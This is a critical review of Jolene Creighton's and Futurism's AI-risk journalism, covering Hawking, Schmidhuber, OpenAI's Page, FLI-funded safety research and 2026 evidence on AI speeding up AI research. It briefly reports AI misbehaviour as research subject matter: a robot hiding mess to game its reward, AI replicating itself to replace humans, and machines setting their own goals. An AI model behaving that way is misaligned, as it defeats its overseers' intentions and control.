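# Jolene Creighton's Futurism articles on artificial intelligence and its risks

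## Creighton's role at Futurism and its reports of AI warnings

Jolene Creighton is an American science journalist and editor. In 2012 she co-founded From Quarks to Quasars, an organization that aimed to improve public understanding of science. Within a year, over 1.4 million people were following it on Facebook. It merged in 2015 with Futurism, a new science and technology news site, and Creighton became its founding editor-in-chief. From August 2018 her byline also appears on articles from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies. FLI funds research on artificial intelligence (AI) safety, which aims to make AI systems behave as their designers intend and avoid serious harm.

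While Creighton was at Futurism, famous people outside the field of AI, most notably the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, issued a series of public warnings about it, and Futurism carried such warnings to a general readership. Keuka College, where she took her first degree, reported in its profile *Founding Futurism* (2017) that the site had 20 million monthly readers and 100 million monthly video views in April 2017. Later that year, Forbes reported a much lower figure of more than three million unique visitors a month. The two counts may measure different things, since Futurism also had more than 4.5 million Facebook followers, but either one makes it a large outlet for science news.

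AI was one of several subjects Futurism covered. Creighton told Keuka College that deforestation, climate change, genome editing and AI all "demand ongoing conversations". The site was working with FLI by then, more than a year before Creighton's first article for the institute.

### What Creighton wrote and what she edited

An editor-in-chief is responsible for which subjects a publication covers, what standards its writers follow and whether it corrects its mistakes. A byline identifies only the person credited with writing a particular piece, so much of an editor's work appears under other people's names. A present-day editor at Futurism describes the job as editing and assigning, with colleagues taking the byline on many of the projects. In 2017 Creighton had a team of about 70 writers and designers, including a managing editor and an associate editor, so a routine news report could have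 run without her seeing it.

By this test, very little of Futurism's AI coverage is clearly Creighton's. The best candidate is *OpenAI Wants to Make Safe AI*, a first-person interview with a policy adviser at OpenAI. A published list of Creighton's writing includes it, dated March 18, 2018, but Futurism's own copy has no byline. A 2018 interview with the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber is also in the first person and has no byline. Both interviews took place in Dubai, which is equally consistent with one reporter on one trip and with two colleagues. FLI's copy of a 2016 Futurism article on machine morality credits only "a guest blogger".

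Creighton's best-documented bylines are at FLI. They appear on an August 30, 2018 article about research on AI policy, *Governing AI* (Creighton, 2018), and a December 2018 interview, *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World* (Creighton, 2018). FLI's monthly bulletin, *FLI August, 2018 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2018), also names her as the writer of the August article.

Even FLI's credits can be unreliable. The institute credits all of Kumar's *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (2016) to one author and dates it to one day in September 2016, but the page includes an unsigned interview that mentions a paper from a 2018 conference. Someone added the interview at least a year and a half later, and the byline doesn't establish who wrote it.

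It is also unclear when Creighton left Futurism. In October 2018, some six weeks after her first FLI article, the Finding Genius Podcast still introduced her through her work as Futurism's editor-in-chief, so her work for the two may have overlapped. She wrote for FLI but may never have held a post there. In the August newsletter, Kumar lists what the institute's people did that month, and Creighton is not among them. When the news site Interesting Engineering hired her as editor-in-chief in December 2020, its announcement listed FLI with NBC and Business Insider among the outlets that had published her work.

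### Hawking's warning, November 2017

In November 2017, Futurism staff writer Dom Galeon summarized an interview that Stephen Hawking had given to the magazine WIRED. The World Economic Forum republished the piece under Galeon's name. *Stephen Hawking warns AI could replace humanity* begins with space travel, reporting that Hawking believed humanity had reached "the point of no return" and would need a second planet. Galeon gives two reasons for this, a growing population and "the imminent threat" of AI. He then quotes the line that supplied the headline, "I fear that AI may replace humans altogether."

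The report does include a mechanism, which Hawking describes in two sentences. People design computer viruses, so someone will design an AI that "improves and replicates itself", and the result will be a "new form of life that outperforms humans". His argument rests mainly on human behavior. People write viruses even though they are harmful, and Hawking reasoned that among enough people with the necessary skill, somebody will do the same with AI. This could happen without an accident or a machine turning against its maker.

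The comparison with viruses is strongest if a few people could build a self-improving AI on their own, as they could a virus. If it takes a large company and a great deal of money, there are far fewer potential builders, and governments can find them. The argument also requires the AI to keep improving well past human ability instead of stalling. Even an AI that outperformed people would not yet have replaced them. For that, machines would have to take over things people depend on, and they would need a reason to do so, whether a goal of their own or an instruction from someone else. Galeon neither fills these gaps nor mentions them. The article reports what Hawking feared and roughly how it might begin, but doesn't explain how AI would end up replacing people.

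Galeon writes that Hawking, "it seems, was referring to" the technological singularity. Futurism's unsigned interview with Schmidhuber defines the singularity as the point at which advances in AI produce a machine smarter than humans. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Futurism's writers tended to call "true" AI, can handle a broad range of problems, including ones its designers did not foresee, but might be no cleverer than an ordinary person. Hawking's quoted words fit neither term exactly. He was describing a process close to what researchers call recursive self-improvement, in which a system makes itself better at improving itself. Such a process could lead to the singularity, but a machine could in principle be smarter than any human without being able to improve or copy itself. By treating this process as the singularity, Galeon could apply dates that other people had proposed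 for the singularity to what Hawking feared.

The dates are the weakest part of the report. Near the top, Galeon writes that Hawking warned AI "will soon become super intelligent", but further down he concedes that Hawking "didn't exactly offer a time table". Hawking's quoted words include neither "soon" nor anything like it, so the urgency in the opening paragraphs is largely Galeon's own. Galeon suggests that the singularity might fall within the 100 years that Hawking had allowed for humanity's survival on Earth. But Hawking's 100 years was a deadline for leaving the planet, set with overpopulation in mind as well as AI, and not a forecast of when machines will overtake people. Galeon then cites two men who expected the singularity within 30 years: Masayoshi Son, the chief executive of the investment company SoftBank, and Ray Kurzweil, an engineer at Google. He gives no reasoning for either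 estimate, and soon afterwards writes that "we still have miles to go" before truly intelligent AI.

Galeon does note that "quite a number of experts" regard such warnings as needless fear-mongering that could distort the public's idea of AI. But he neither names nor quotes any of them, though he names Hawking, Musk, Bill Gates, Son and Kurzweil, so readers have no source to consult for the objection. The objection, as he states it, is also more about how the warnings affect public opinion than whether they are true, so it doesn't answer Hawking's argument about viruses.

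The report gives several remedies, most of them from earlier statements by Hawking. He had told The Times in March 2017 that controlling AI would take "some form of world government", and he had called for a ban on military AI. Galeon judges that the world had largely ignored Hawking's warnings on weapons and jobs. For weapons this was too strong, or soon became so. Kumar reports that by August 2018 a majority of the countries in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons wanted to move toward considering a ban, but a handful could block them because the talks required consensus. (FLI was itself campaigning for a ban.) Galeon himself recommends that people "take the necessary precautions", but does not say which. He also does not address an oddity in the plan to leave Earth. Moving to another planet would help with overcrowding, but it is hard to see why it would protect anyone from a machine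 more capable than its makers.

Fortune covered the same interview, but Futurism's report is mostly better. Price (2017), in *Stephen Hawking Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence*, gives the interview three short paragraphs and adds a fourth on how Hawking's doctoral thesis had crashed Cambridge University's website. She quotes nothing he said about AI and mentions no critics. Her first sentence says Hawking "thinks that one day robots will actually replace humanity completely", whereas Futurism reported that he fears AI "may" do so. Price thus presents his fear as a prediction and changes software into robots. She keeps the idea that AI could improve and copy itself but omits the comparison with viruses, which was Hawking's reason for expecting someone to build such AI.

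Price's version is more careful in that it gives no date and does not call the danger imminent. She also links the case for colonies on other planets only to overcrowding, while Galeon gives AI as a second reason for leaving. Fortune's coverage suggests that the alarm in Futurism's headline was not unique to Futurism, since both outlets led with the same sentence from a wide-ranging interview despite having quite different readers.

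### Musk and jobs

There is much less evidence on Musk and on employment, only a few lines in Galeon's article. No separate Futurism report on either subject from 2015 to 2018, by Creighton or anyone else, has been found, though a site of that size may well have published several.

Galeon introduces Musk and Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, as "experts" who had made arguments similar to Hawking's and who see AI as a possible cause of "humanity's demise". He does not quote Musk or explain why Musk thought so. By contrast, the writer Martin Ford (2018) observes in *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with people in the field, that the media regularly report such warnings and that none of the prominent public figures behind them is an actual AI expert. Ford counts Hawking among these figures and singles out Musk for "especially extreme rhetoric", such as the remark that AI research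 is "summoning the demon".

Ford's criticism of the label is fair, but it does less to weaken the warnings themselves, which should be judged by their reasons. Some AI researchers were also concerned. Musk and Hawking signed FLI's Asilomar AI Principles, 23 statements on the safe and beneficial development of AI, and Kumar notes that leading researchers such as Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Demis Hassabis signed them too. Signing the principles did not mean predicting that machines would replace humanity. Still, any of these researchers could have told Futurism's readers which parts of Hawking's fear a specialist took seriously, and Galeon's report doesn't include a specialist's view.

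The description of Musk also leaves out his links to OpenAI and FLI. Galeon identifies him as the head of SpaceX and Tesla, but by 2017 Musk had also co-founded OpenAI, and his donations had helped pay for FLI's research grants, according to a note at the end of Creighton's first article for the institute. With these facts, readers would have known that Musk was funding possible remedies and had a stake in the field he was warning about. The facts are also relevant to Futurism, which was working with FLI in the year it reported the Hawking interview. Nothing indicates that the institute influenced the report, and Galeon does not mention FLI in it.

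Galeon gives jobs even less space. He recalls that Hawking had cautioned about AI's effect on middle-class employment, then adds that "some would argue" that intelligent machines are already taking people's work. He gives no figures and names no occupation. He presents job losses and military AI as signs that the world is not listening, then returns to the larger fear. Of the dangers in the article, these were the two on which a reporter in 2017 could have gathered evidence.

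This coverage shows what Futurism chose to publish while Creighton was its editor, but it does not establish what she believed. Her recorded remarks from the period differ in tone from Galeon's report. In 2018, the Finding Genius Podcast paraphrased her as saying that the worst-case scenarios of technology's critics are typically absurd and have little or no chance of coming true, though she was speaking of technology in general. Her own words to Keuka College, seven months before the Hawking report, are better evidence of her views. She spoke of doing the necessary research early so that new technology would arrive "safe and not something to be feared".

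## The 2018 interviews with Jürgen Schmidhuber and Michael Page

Early in 2018, a few months after the Hawking report, Futurism published two short articles about conversations in Dubai. One was with Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who directed the Swiss AI lab IDSIA and had co-founded an AI company, NNAISENSE. The other was with Michael Page, the policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI. In both articles, the unnamed writer's conclusions go further than the quotations. The first article presented a machine smarter than humans as certain to come, which Schmidhuber came close to saying, but with a condition attached. The second claimed that the people trying to make such a machine safe did not know where to begin, but Page did not say this.

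### Schmidhuber's forecast

The podcast World Transformed quoted the Schmidhuber article in February 2018 and gave its headline as "The 'Father of Artificial Intelligence' Says Singularity Is 30 Years Away". Schmidhuber himself was more guarded. He told Futurism that the singularity was 30 years away "if the trend doesn't break", and that there would be cheap devices with as many connections as a human brain, running much faster. The devices could be a further condition or simply what he expected the trend to produce, but in either case the forecast depends on both the trend and the devices.

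The article does not explain which trend he meant. He had described it a year earlier in Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*. The same amount of computing, he said, becomes ten times cheaper every five years, and so a million times cheaper in 30. He also said that the human cortex has perhaps ten billion neurons, each with about 10,000 connections, for a total of 100 trillion connections.

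Before Schmidhuber's forecast, the article lists three other dates for the singularity. Louis Rosenberg, a technology entrepreneur, expected it in 2030, Patrick Winston of MIT in 2040 and Ray Kurzweil in 2045. Schmidhuber's 30 years would end in 2048, the latest of the four, although the writer introduces his forecast as "rather soon". The writer also dismisses the gap between the first three as "just 15 years". That gap was large for anyone who had to prepare, since in 2018 Rosenberg's date was 12 years away and Kurzweil's was 27.

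### One brain and all brains

The writer also says that in 50 years a small, cheap device may compute as much as all human brains combined. That is only 20 years after the article's date for a device that matches a single brain, so computers would have to improve very quickly in between.

About 7.6 billion people were alive in 2018. If the first device has the power of one brain, its successors must become 7.6 billion times more powerful in 20 years. That takes about 33 doublings (2³³ is 8.6 billion), or one every seven months. If the first device already runs a million times faster than a brain, its successors need to become only 7,600 times more powerful. That takes about 13 doublings (2¹³ is 8,192), or one every 18 months.

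Schmidhuber's trend fits the second case almost exactly. A tenfold gain every five years is a doubling every 18 months, or a factor of 10,000 in 20 years. If the first device equaled one brain, the same trend would take about 49 years to reach all human brains, and the second date would move from 2068 to nearly 2100. The forecast therefore depends on what "much faster" means, and the article gives no number.

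A rough calculation, based partly on his later figures, suggests that his two dates are consistent with each other. In a podcast interview transcribed in StationLM's *AI Pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2026), he said that Konrad Zuse's 1941 computer managed about one operation per second, and that computers have become ten times cheaper every five years since. If that continues, the price of Zuse's machine will buy a little over 10²¹ operations per second in 2048. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ connections carries ten signals a second, a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the 2048 machine would be about two million times faster.

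By the same calculation, a machine at that price would have matched one brain in raw operations by about 2016, two years before the interview, yet no computer of 2016 was as intelligent as a person. The article discusses only the hardware. Enough computing power may be necessary for human-level intelligence, but someone also has to find the right learning method and give it the right experience to learn from.

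### "All evidence"

The writer ends by conceding that nobody can say exactly when the singularity will come, then claims that "all evidence points to the fact that the singularity will happen". The article's only evidence is four people's forecasts and Schmidhuber's argument from hardware. The writer gives no reasoning for three of the forecasts, so readers cannot tell whether they are independent or sound. Schmidhuber's argument is conditional, but the writer omits the condition from the final sentence.

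Schmidhuber also compares the arrival of superintelligent machines with the emergence of life from chemistry 3.5 billion years ago, and says the universe is "making a similar step forward" toward complexity. The analogy shows how important he thinks the change would be, but it is weak evidence that the change will happen. Creighton writes that life began with a random combination of elements, and a chance event in the distant past is a poor guide to the next 30 years.

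Schmidhuber was not a neutral judge either. NNAISENSE aimed to build the first practical general-purpose AI, according to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), which reports a speech he gave in June 2017. He repeated several phrases from that speech in Dubai eight months later, including the comparison with the origin of life. In the June speech he was less exact about the date, saying that he expected AI comparable to human intelligence "within the next few decades" and that "no one can say exactly when".

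The phrase "all evidence" also implies that informed people agree, but some still don't. In the interview *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term". He objects largely that such talk has come to dominate public debate and does harm there. That is a reasonable worry, but it doesn't show that superintelligent machines are impossible. The AI results of 2026 have made the idea much harder to dismiss, so the writer's conclusion now looks stronger than the argument for it.

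### The question nobody asked

The Schmidhuber article does not discuss any danger. This is odd because he was describing much the same future as Hawking, whose fears Futurism had reported three months earlier. Schmidhuber said the development "transcends humankind and life itself" and that it was "going to be awesome". The writer highlights the first remark but does not ask what would become of humankind.

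Schmidhuber told Deutsche Telekom that he was "not worried at all" and that nobody else had reason to be. He said that machines smarter than people in every important respect would take the universe to a higher level of complexity and spread across the Milky Way. People would no longer be the pinnacle of creation, and he doubted that it was desirable for them to remain so. In the speech that TelecomTV reported, he said that the AI civilization would "set its own goals" and expand where humans could not follow.

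His answer addresses what is valuable but not whether people would be safe. A reader could welcome a galaxy full of intelligent machines and still want to know what happens to the people on Earth while the machines pursue their own goals. Hawking and Schmidhuber make similar predictions, but Hawking fears the outcome and Schmidhuber delights in it, mostly because they disagree about how much it matters that humans stay in charge. The article could have explained this disagreement, but it presents only Schmidhuber's delight.

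### Page and the "impossible task"

The Page interview, dated a month later, has the opposite mood. Futurism headlined it *OpenAI Wants to Make Safe AI, but That May Be an Impossible Task* and added beneath, "There may be no way to protect ourselves from AI." In the fourth paragraph, the writer states without hedging that the "great minds" trying to create safe AI and regulate it "have little clue what they're doing" and "don't even know where to begin".

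Page's remarks were narrower. He said his job was to "look at the long-term policy implications of advanced AI". When the writer asked what that meant in practice, he replied, "I'm still trying to figure that out." He was looking for ways things could go wrong, especially choices made now that might leave people in a position they could not escape. He said this work might achieve nothing, either because the future could be "so uncertain there's nothing we can do" or because people could predict it but still be unable to do much "because the technology is too immature".

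Page made both remarks in answer to a question he had just asked himself, what anyone could do "today, if anything". The headline keeps his uncertainty but changes the subject from what policy can achieve now to whether safe AI is possible at all. In the writer's paraphrase of the second remark, which changes more, people work out how to protect themselves and then discover that "we simply can't do it". Page's reason was that the technology was immature, an obstacle that time might remove, but the paraphrase makes it sound permanent.

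The article also treats two different problems as one. AI policy deals with who may build powerful systems, under what rules, and how governments and companies can hold one another to those rules. Getting a system to do what its designers intend is a technical problem, and researchers can make progress on it while policy advisers work on theirs. The writer quotes nobody who worked on the technical problem.

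In June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley had already set out five research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, using a cleaning robot as their example. The robot might knock over a vase to cross the room faster. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might cover the mess up. It might try a wet mop on an electrical outlet. Its owners cannot check everything it does, so it has to learn from occasional feedback. It also needs to behave sensibly in buildings unlike the ones where it trained.

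A year later, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which describes a method for teaching a system a goal that nobody can easily write down. A person watches pairs of short clips of the system's behavior and picks the better one. A program learns from these choices to predict what the person would prefer, and the system then trains to score well on the prediction. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices. Neither paper explained how to control a machine much smarter than its makers, so the writer could fairly have said that researchers had no solution, though they did know where to begin.

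Creighton had better grounds on policy. Page was candid about how little he knew, and when Creighton asked where humanity and AI would be in one year or in five, he said, "I have no idea." It is newsworthy that a policy adviser at a leading AI lab could not yet say what his job consisted of. Creighton quotes him fully enough for a careful reader to notice where the headline goes too far, and attributes some of the confusion to the field being new. The headline's "little clue" is still too strong, since other people were already researching AI policy, the subject of Creighton's first article for FLI that August.

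The article also discloses more about Musk than the Hawking report did, noting that he founded OpenAI and had left its board that year to avoid conflicts of interest with Tesla. But it lists FLI among the groups of "the world's most renowned experts" without mentioning Futurism's own ties to FLI.

### Where the forecasts stand

Schmidhuber's date is still 22 years away, and he thinks the computing trend behind it has held. On a podcast that StationLM transcribed in July 2026, he said computing was still getting ten times cheaper every five years. He said the limit on AI is now the robot's body. Computers improved about a millionfold in 30 years, while he thought today's robots were perhaps three times better than those of 25 years ago. He recalled a childlike robot that invented its own experiments to learn how the world works. After about three experiments, a tendon or a finger would break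 and a technician had to fix it.

He also said that a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, will not lead to AGI by itself. Such a model predicts what comes next. In his account, an intelligent agent also needs a controller, a second network that uses the predictions to compare actions and choose the one with the highest predicted reward. A baby learns to predict what will happen by moving its hands and watching the results, and he thinks machines will have to learn about the physical world in a similar way.

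He made the same point throughout 2026. He told an audience in May that AI "has not yet conquered" the physical world, according to Media Marketing's *While the world is discovering ChatGPT* (2026). The show notes to The Information Bottleneck's *Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2026) give his test for AGI as a robot that can use human tools. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026), he writes that self-improving software has become practical but that full self-improvement also requires self-improving hardware. He again has a professional interest in this. Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026) announced in September that he was joining the company as chief scientific adviser, and quoted him as saying that the future lies in "physical AI".

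This is consistent with what he said in Dubai, but it adds a large condition that Futurism's readers never saw. He still hopes to see AI smarter than himself in his lifetime. He was born in 1963 and would be 85 in 2048, so this hope is compatible with the earlier date.

Others expect AGI much sooner. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expected it within two to three years. In November his co-founder Shane Legg provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. An AI could meet that definition and still be unable to mend a pipe, so Legg and Schmidhuber disagree less than their dates suggest.

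Both men at DeepMind help run a company that is trying to build AGI, but their forecasts deserve some weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that nearly every group had expected slower progress. Company leaders were the main exception, and they were only a little too optimistic. What they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. Academic researchers did far worse on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median guess was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Less than two years later, AI systems helped to prove one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis. Because specialists made errors that large, a list of four dates was never strong evidence.

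In November 2026, soon after the Riemann proof, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* asked whether the singularity had arrived and answered not yet, because human researchers still set the agenda and have to interpret the results. The best guess about timing in the two Futurism articles may turn out to be an aside in the Page interview, whose writer thought that truly intelligent technology could change people's lives "as soon as the next decade".

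Page made no forecast, but he hoped that five years later there would be "thousands of people thinking about this". The five years ended in March 2023. In 2022 roughly 400 people worked full time on AI safety, about 300 of them on technical research and 100 on policy and other non-technical work. By September 2025 the total was about 1,100, with 600 on technical research and 500 on non-technical work. These estimates come from lists of organizations and their staff. They leave out many people in universities and companies who work on safety under another name, and they include some people whose employers also do other work.

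By that measure, Page's hope was far from fulfilled in 2023, and there were still fewer than 2,000 full-time staff in 2025. "Thinking about this" is a lower bar than a full-time job, though, and 2,000 to 2,500 people were expected to complete AI safety training programs alone in 2026. By the looser standard there are probably thousands now, a few years later than he hoped. Non-technical work, Page's own area, grew fastest, increasing about fivefold between 2022 and 2025 while technical research doubled, although some of the increase may come from more thorough counting.

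## Reports on safety research at Futurism and the Future of Life Institute

In July 2016, a year and a half before the Dubai interviews, Futurism published an article about Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Duke University who wanted to build AI that could make moral judgments. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) posted a copy, *The Evolution of AI* (2016). FLI was also funding the research with a $200,000 grant, according to its article *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence*.

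### Learning morality from examples

Creighton opens with a child on a bicycle swerving in front of a self-driving car, which can hit the child, another car or a tree. Conitzer's team collected people's moral choices instead of trying to write a rule for such cases. They used machine learning to look for a pattern in those choices, which they hoped would predict what people would choose in a new case.

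*Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) describes how a program might learn from people's moral judgments. Programs of the time understood ordinary language too poorly to read a dilemma, so the team proposed describing each one as a list of features. When the dilemma is who should receive a donated kidney, the features might include how urgently a patient needs it and how likely the patient's body is to reject it. People judge a set of cases, and the program learns from their judgments how much each feature counts.

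In an invented example, a hospital has one kidney and two patients. The program records how many years each has waited and how many years of life each would gain.

| Invented case | Patient A | Patient B | Most people choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | waited 6, gains 10 | waited 2, gains 12 | A |
| 2 | waited 3, gains 5 | waited 2, gains 15 | B |
| 3 | waited 4, gains 8 | waited 1, gains 12 | B |

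One rule that fits all three answers is to add each patient's years of waiting to the years of life they would gain, then give the kidney to the patient with the higher total. In a new pair, A has waited five years and would gain ten, while B has waited two and would gain 11. The totals are 15 and 13, so the program predicts that people would choose A. Other rules also fit the answers, since a year of waiting could count for anything between half a year and one and a third years of life. All of these rules favor A here, but they would give different results in closer cases, and the program would need more answers to decide between them.

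Conitzer himself criticized the method, telling Futurism that the same survey a hundred years ago would have produced answers that were "much more racist, sexist". People a century from now may be just as appalled by how we treat animals. If the people in the invented example tended to pass over foreign-born patients, and the program recorded birthplace, it would learn to do the same, which would make its predictions more accurate.

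According to the 2017 paper, combining many people's views should cancel out individual mistakes, and the program might also find moral principles that nobody had noticed. This only partly answers Conitzer's worry, because averaging removes mistakes that people make independently but leaves in place a prejudice that most of them share. New principles might help more if people saw that a principle they accepted conflicted with some of their own verdicts, though people, rather than the program, would then be correcting the mistakes.

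Another difficulty was that obligations depend on the past. In the "trust game", one player has $100 and can give any part of it to a second player. The experimenter triples the gift, and the second player may return some of the money. A selfish second player would return nothing, so a selfish first player would give nothing, yet real people usually give in both roles. Conitzer and colleagues think many people feel it is wrong to keep everything after someone has trusted them. Modeling the second player as generally kind does not capture this, because the obligation arises from what the first player did. The team could adjust the players' preferences to include such obligations, but only for two-player games where both players can see everything that happens.

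Early results were modest. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer*, reports that the team's best program correctly predicted 55% of people's moral ratings on a five-point scale, compared with 20% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because if most ratings were the same number, a program could do much better than 20% by always choosing it.

The article is about the danger of programs making bad decisions rather than turning on people. The writer reports Conitzer's view that "rogue AI" was not a viable threat at the time and would not be for "a long, long time". Conitzer's quoted words are less sweeping. He thought human-like AI was "quite far away", but said that to computer scientists this might mean "just on the order of decades", and that it made sense to think ahead. The writer then promises no "Terminator-styled apocalypse" for at least "the next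 few years". A reader could take any of these three time spans as the article's estimate. Sixteen months later, Galeon wrote in the same publication that the threat was imminent.

### The grant series

FLI's copy ends with a note that the article is part of a series on the institute's AI safety grants, which were funded by Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organization. The two outlets were therefore connected at least two years before Creighton's byline appeared at FLI.

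Republication need not mean that FLI influenced the choice of story, the sources or the text, since it could have asked for the article after Futurism had finished it. There is no evidence that FLI commissioned, paid for or checked the article, and the writer disclosed the grant near the top. Still, FLI stood to gain from good publicity for research it had funded, and the writer quotes only Conitzer. An obvious second source would have been a philosopher who doubts that surveys can reveal right and wrong.

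The writer also says of the project, "That's what we're trying to do now." This "we" may mean humanity, but it makes the writer sound like one of the team. The version Kumar used for FLI's profile of Conitzer has "this team" instead.

Two of Creighton's own articles for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) carry the same note about the grants, and FLI reused one of the articles in a profile of the researcher it describes. FLI published this series and helped fund the research it covers, so the articles are closer to those in a university magazine than to independent news. That is a reason to expect friendly coverage, although Creighton reports several admissions by the researchers of how little they had achieved.

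### Creighton's articles for FLI

Creighton's work for the institute began on July 27, 2018, shortly before the August article on governance. In *Machine Reasoning and the Rise of Artificial General Intelligences*, Creighton (2018) interviewed Bart Selman of Cornell University, who was studying whether AI would keep accelerating once it reached human level. Selman used computational complexity theory, which measures how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Because some problems are inherently harder than others, the theory can indicate which abilities machines are likely to gain first.

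Selman warned against blanket statements about when machines would surpass people, but he expected that in 20 or 30 years machines would "have likely built up the same knowledge that a young adult has". Creighton introduces this as a forecast that machines' abilities will "vastly outpace our own", and "in rather short order". She also calls progress in machine reasoning exponential, but the evidence is Selman's remark that programs had gone from combining 200 or 300 facts to combining millions over about 25 years. Two data points aren't enough to show that growth is exponential. Creighton therefore goes further than her interviewee at FLI too, as she plainly did in the Dubai articles.

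In the August article, Creighton presents it as a problem that national plans for AI stopped at national borders. She describes the Governance of AI Program (GovAI), a research group at Oxford under the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the political scientist Allan Dafoe. GovAI studied how the technology might develop, how governments and companies would pursue their own interests in it, and what a good system of international rules would look like. Its projects included China's AI strategy, cooperation between companies and governments, and races to develop the technology.

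Jade Leung, a researcher at GovAI, told Creighton that the group lacked "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term". FLI later changed the article's title because, according to a note, "this is not about regulating AI".

The December interview covered André Platzer's work at Carnegie Mellon University on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls something that moves, such as a car or an aircraft. Such a system has to be flexible enough to handle whatever situation arises, but the more flexible it is, the harder it is to predict. Platzer's approach was to model the system and its surroundings mathematically, then prove that the controller always behaves safely within that model.

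A mistake in the proving software could make an unsafe car look safe. Creighton reports that the correctness of every verdict depended on some 66,000 lines of code in the team's earlier program, but depends on only about 2,000 in its successor, KeYmaera X. The rest of the program can search for proofs freely because this small part checks the results. A bug in the search may stop the program from finding a proof, but should not make it accept a false one.

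Even a perfect proof covers only the model. If the model shows the car ahead speeding up when it is braking, the proof no longer applies to what is happening on the road. For the next stage of his research, Creighton reports, Platzer planned to give the system several models and let it switch to whichever best fit its observations.

### Kumar's problem

The most in-depth of these articles is a two-part interview from March 2019 with Ramana Kumar, a safety researcher at DeepMind (not Revathi Kumar, who wrote FLI's newsletter). It also discusses recursive self-improvement, which Hawking had described to WIRED in two sentences. Creighton (2019) distinguishes this process from ordinary training in *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI*. A system in training gets better at its task using code and a training method that people supply, whereas a self-improving system would redesign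 itself.

Ramana Kumar told Creighton that self-improvement could lead to AGI on two "mostly uncontroversial assumptions": that highly competent agents are possible, and that a series of small improvements can produce them. Creighton adds that intelligence would quickly grow at an exponential rate. Neither assumption implies this, since each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Kumar also thought people might reach AGI another way, such as through faster hardware, but that the resulting system could still improve itself afterward.

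Ramana Kumar rejects the obvious way to avoid the danger, which is to forbid self-improvement, because he wants the benefits. He aims for an agent that can build another so capable that people cannot work out in advance whether it is safe. This will not persuade anyone who thinks nobody should build such an agent, and Creighton does not press him on it.

The alternative is to allow only approved changes, such as extra memory. He objects that sorting safe changes from unsafe ones would take such a deep understanding of self-improvement that whoever had it could probably solve the whole problem. He also objects that even a good list of approved changes would leave people doing all the reasoning about safety, and he wants the agent to do some of it.

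Creighton (2019), in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, explains why this is hard. By "safe" Ramana Kumar means that a system reliably produces the outcomes its users want, whatever those are. Conitzer was asking which outcomes a machine should choose, and Ramana Kumar leaves that question aside. He treats a self-improving system as a "parent" that creates a "child". If both act only on what they can prove, the difficulty goes like this:

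1. The child takes an action only after proving that it is safe.
2. The parent cannot check all these proofs beforehand, because it does not know what the child will face.
3. The parent therefore needs a general guarantee that whatever the child proves to be safe really is safe.
4. The child's reasoning is like the parent's, or an extension of it. To guarantee the child's reasoning, the parent would have to guarantee its own.
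5. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out. No consistent proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency, and a system that cannot rule out contradicting itself cannot show that everything it proves is true.

The child may be safe, but the parent cannot prove this in general. The parent could trust a child with a weaker system of reasoning, but then each generation would have to reason less powerfully than the one before.

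Ramana Kumar's team tried a partial solution called model polymorphism. The parent proves an action safe for some number of further steps, rather than for all time, and the proof system isn't given the number. The team wanted to build this in Botworld, a toy world where they could check every detail, and verify it with a theorem prover. Creighton called this a "massive undertaking". They built much of the groundwork and learned what a full proof would require, but finished neither the proof nor a working agent.

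### Self-improvement in 2026

AI now does much of the work of building AI, though not in the way Ramana Kumar's model describes. OpenAI tried to measure this inside the company in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18. In October its agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the gain may come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) also reports uneven results, with agents failing 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models.

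There is also outside evidence of acceleration. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the research nonprofit METR found that the AI company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. The Rundown AI notes that METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But the report leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

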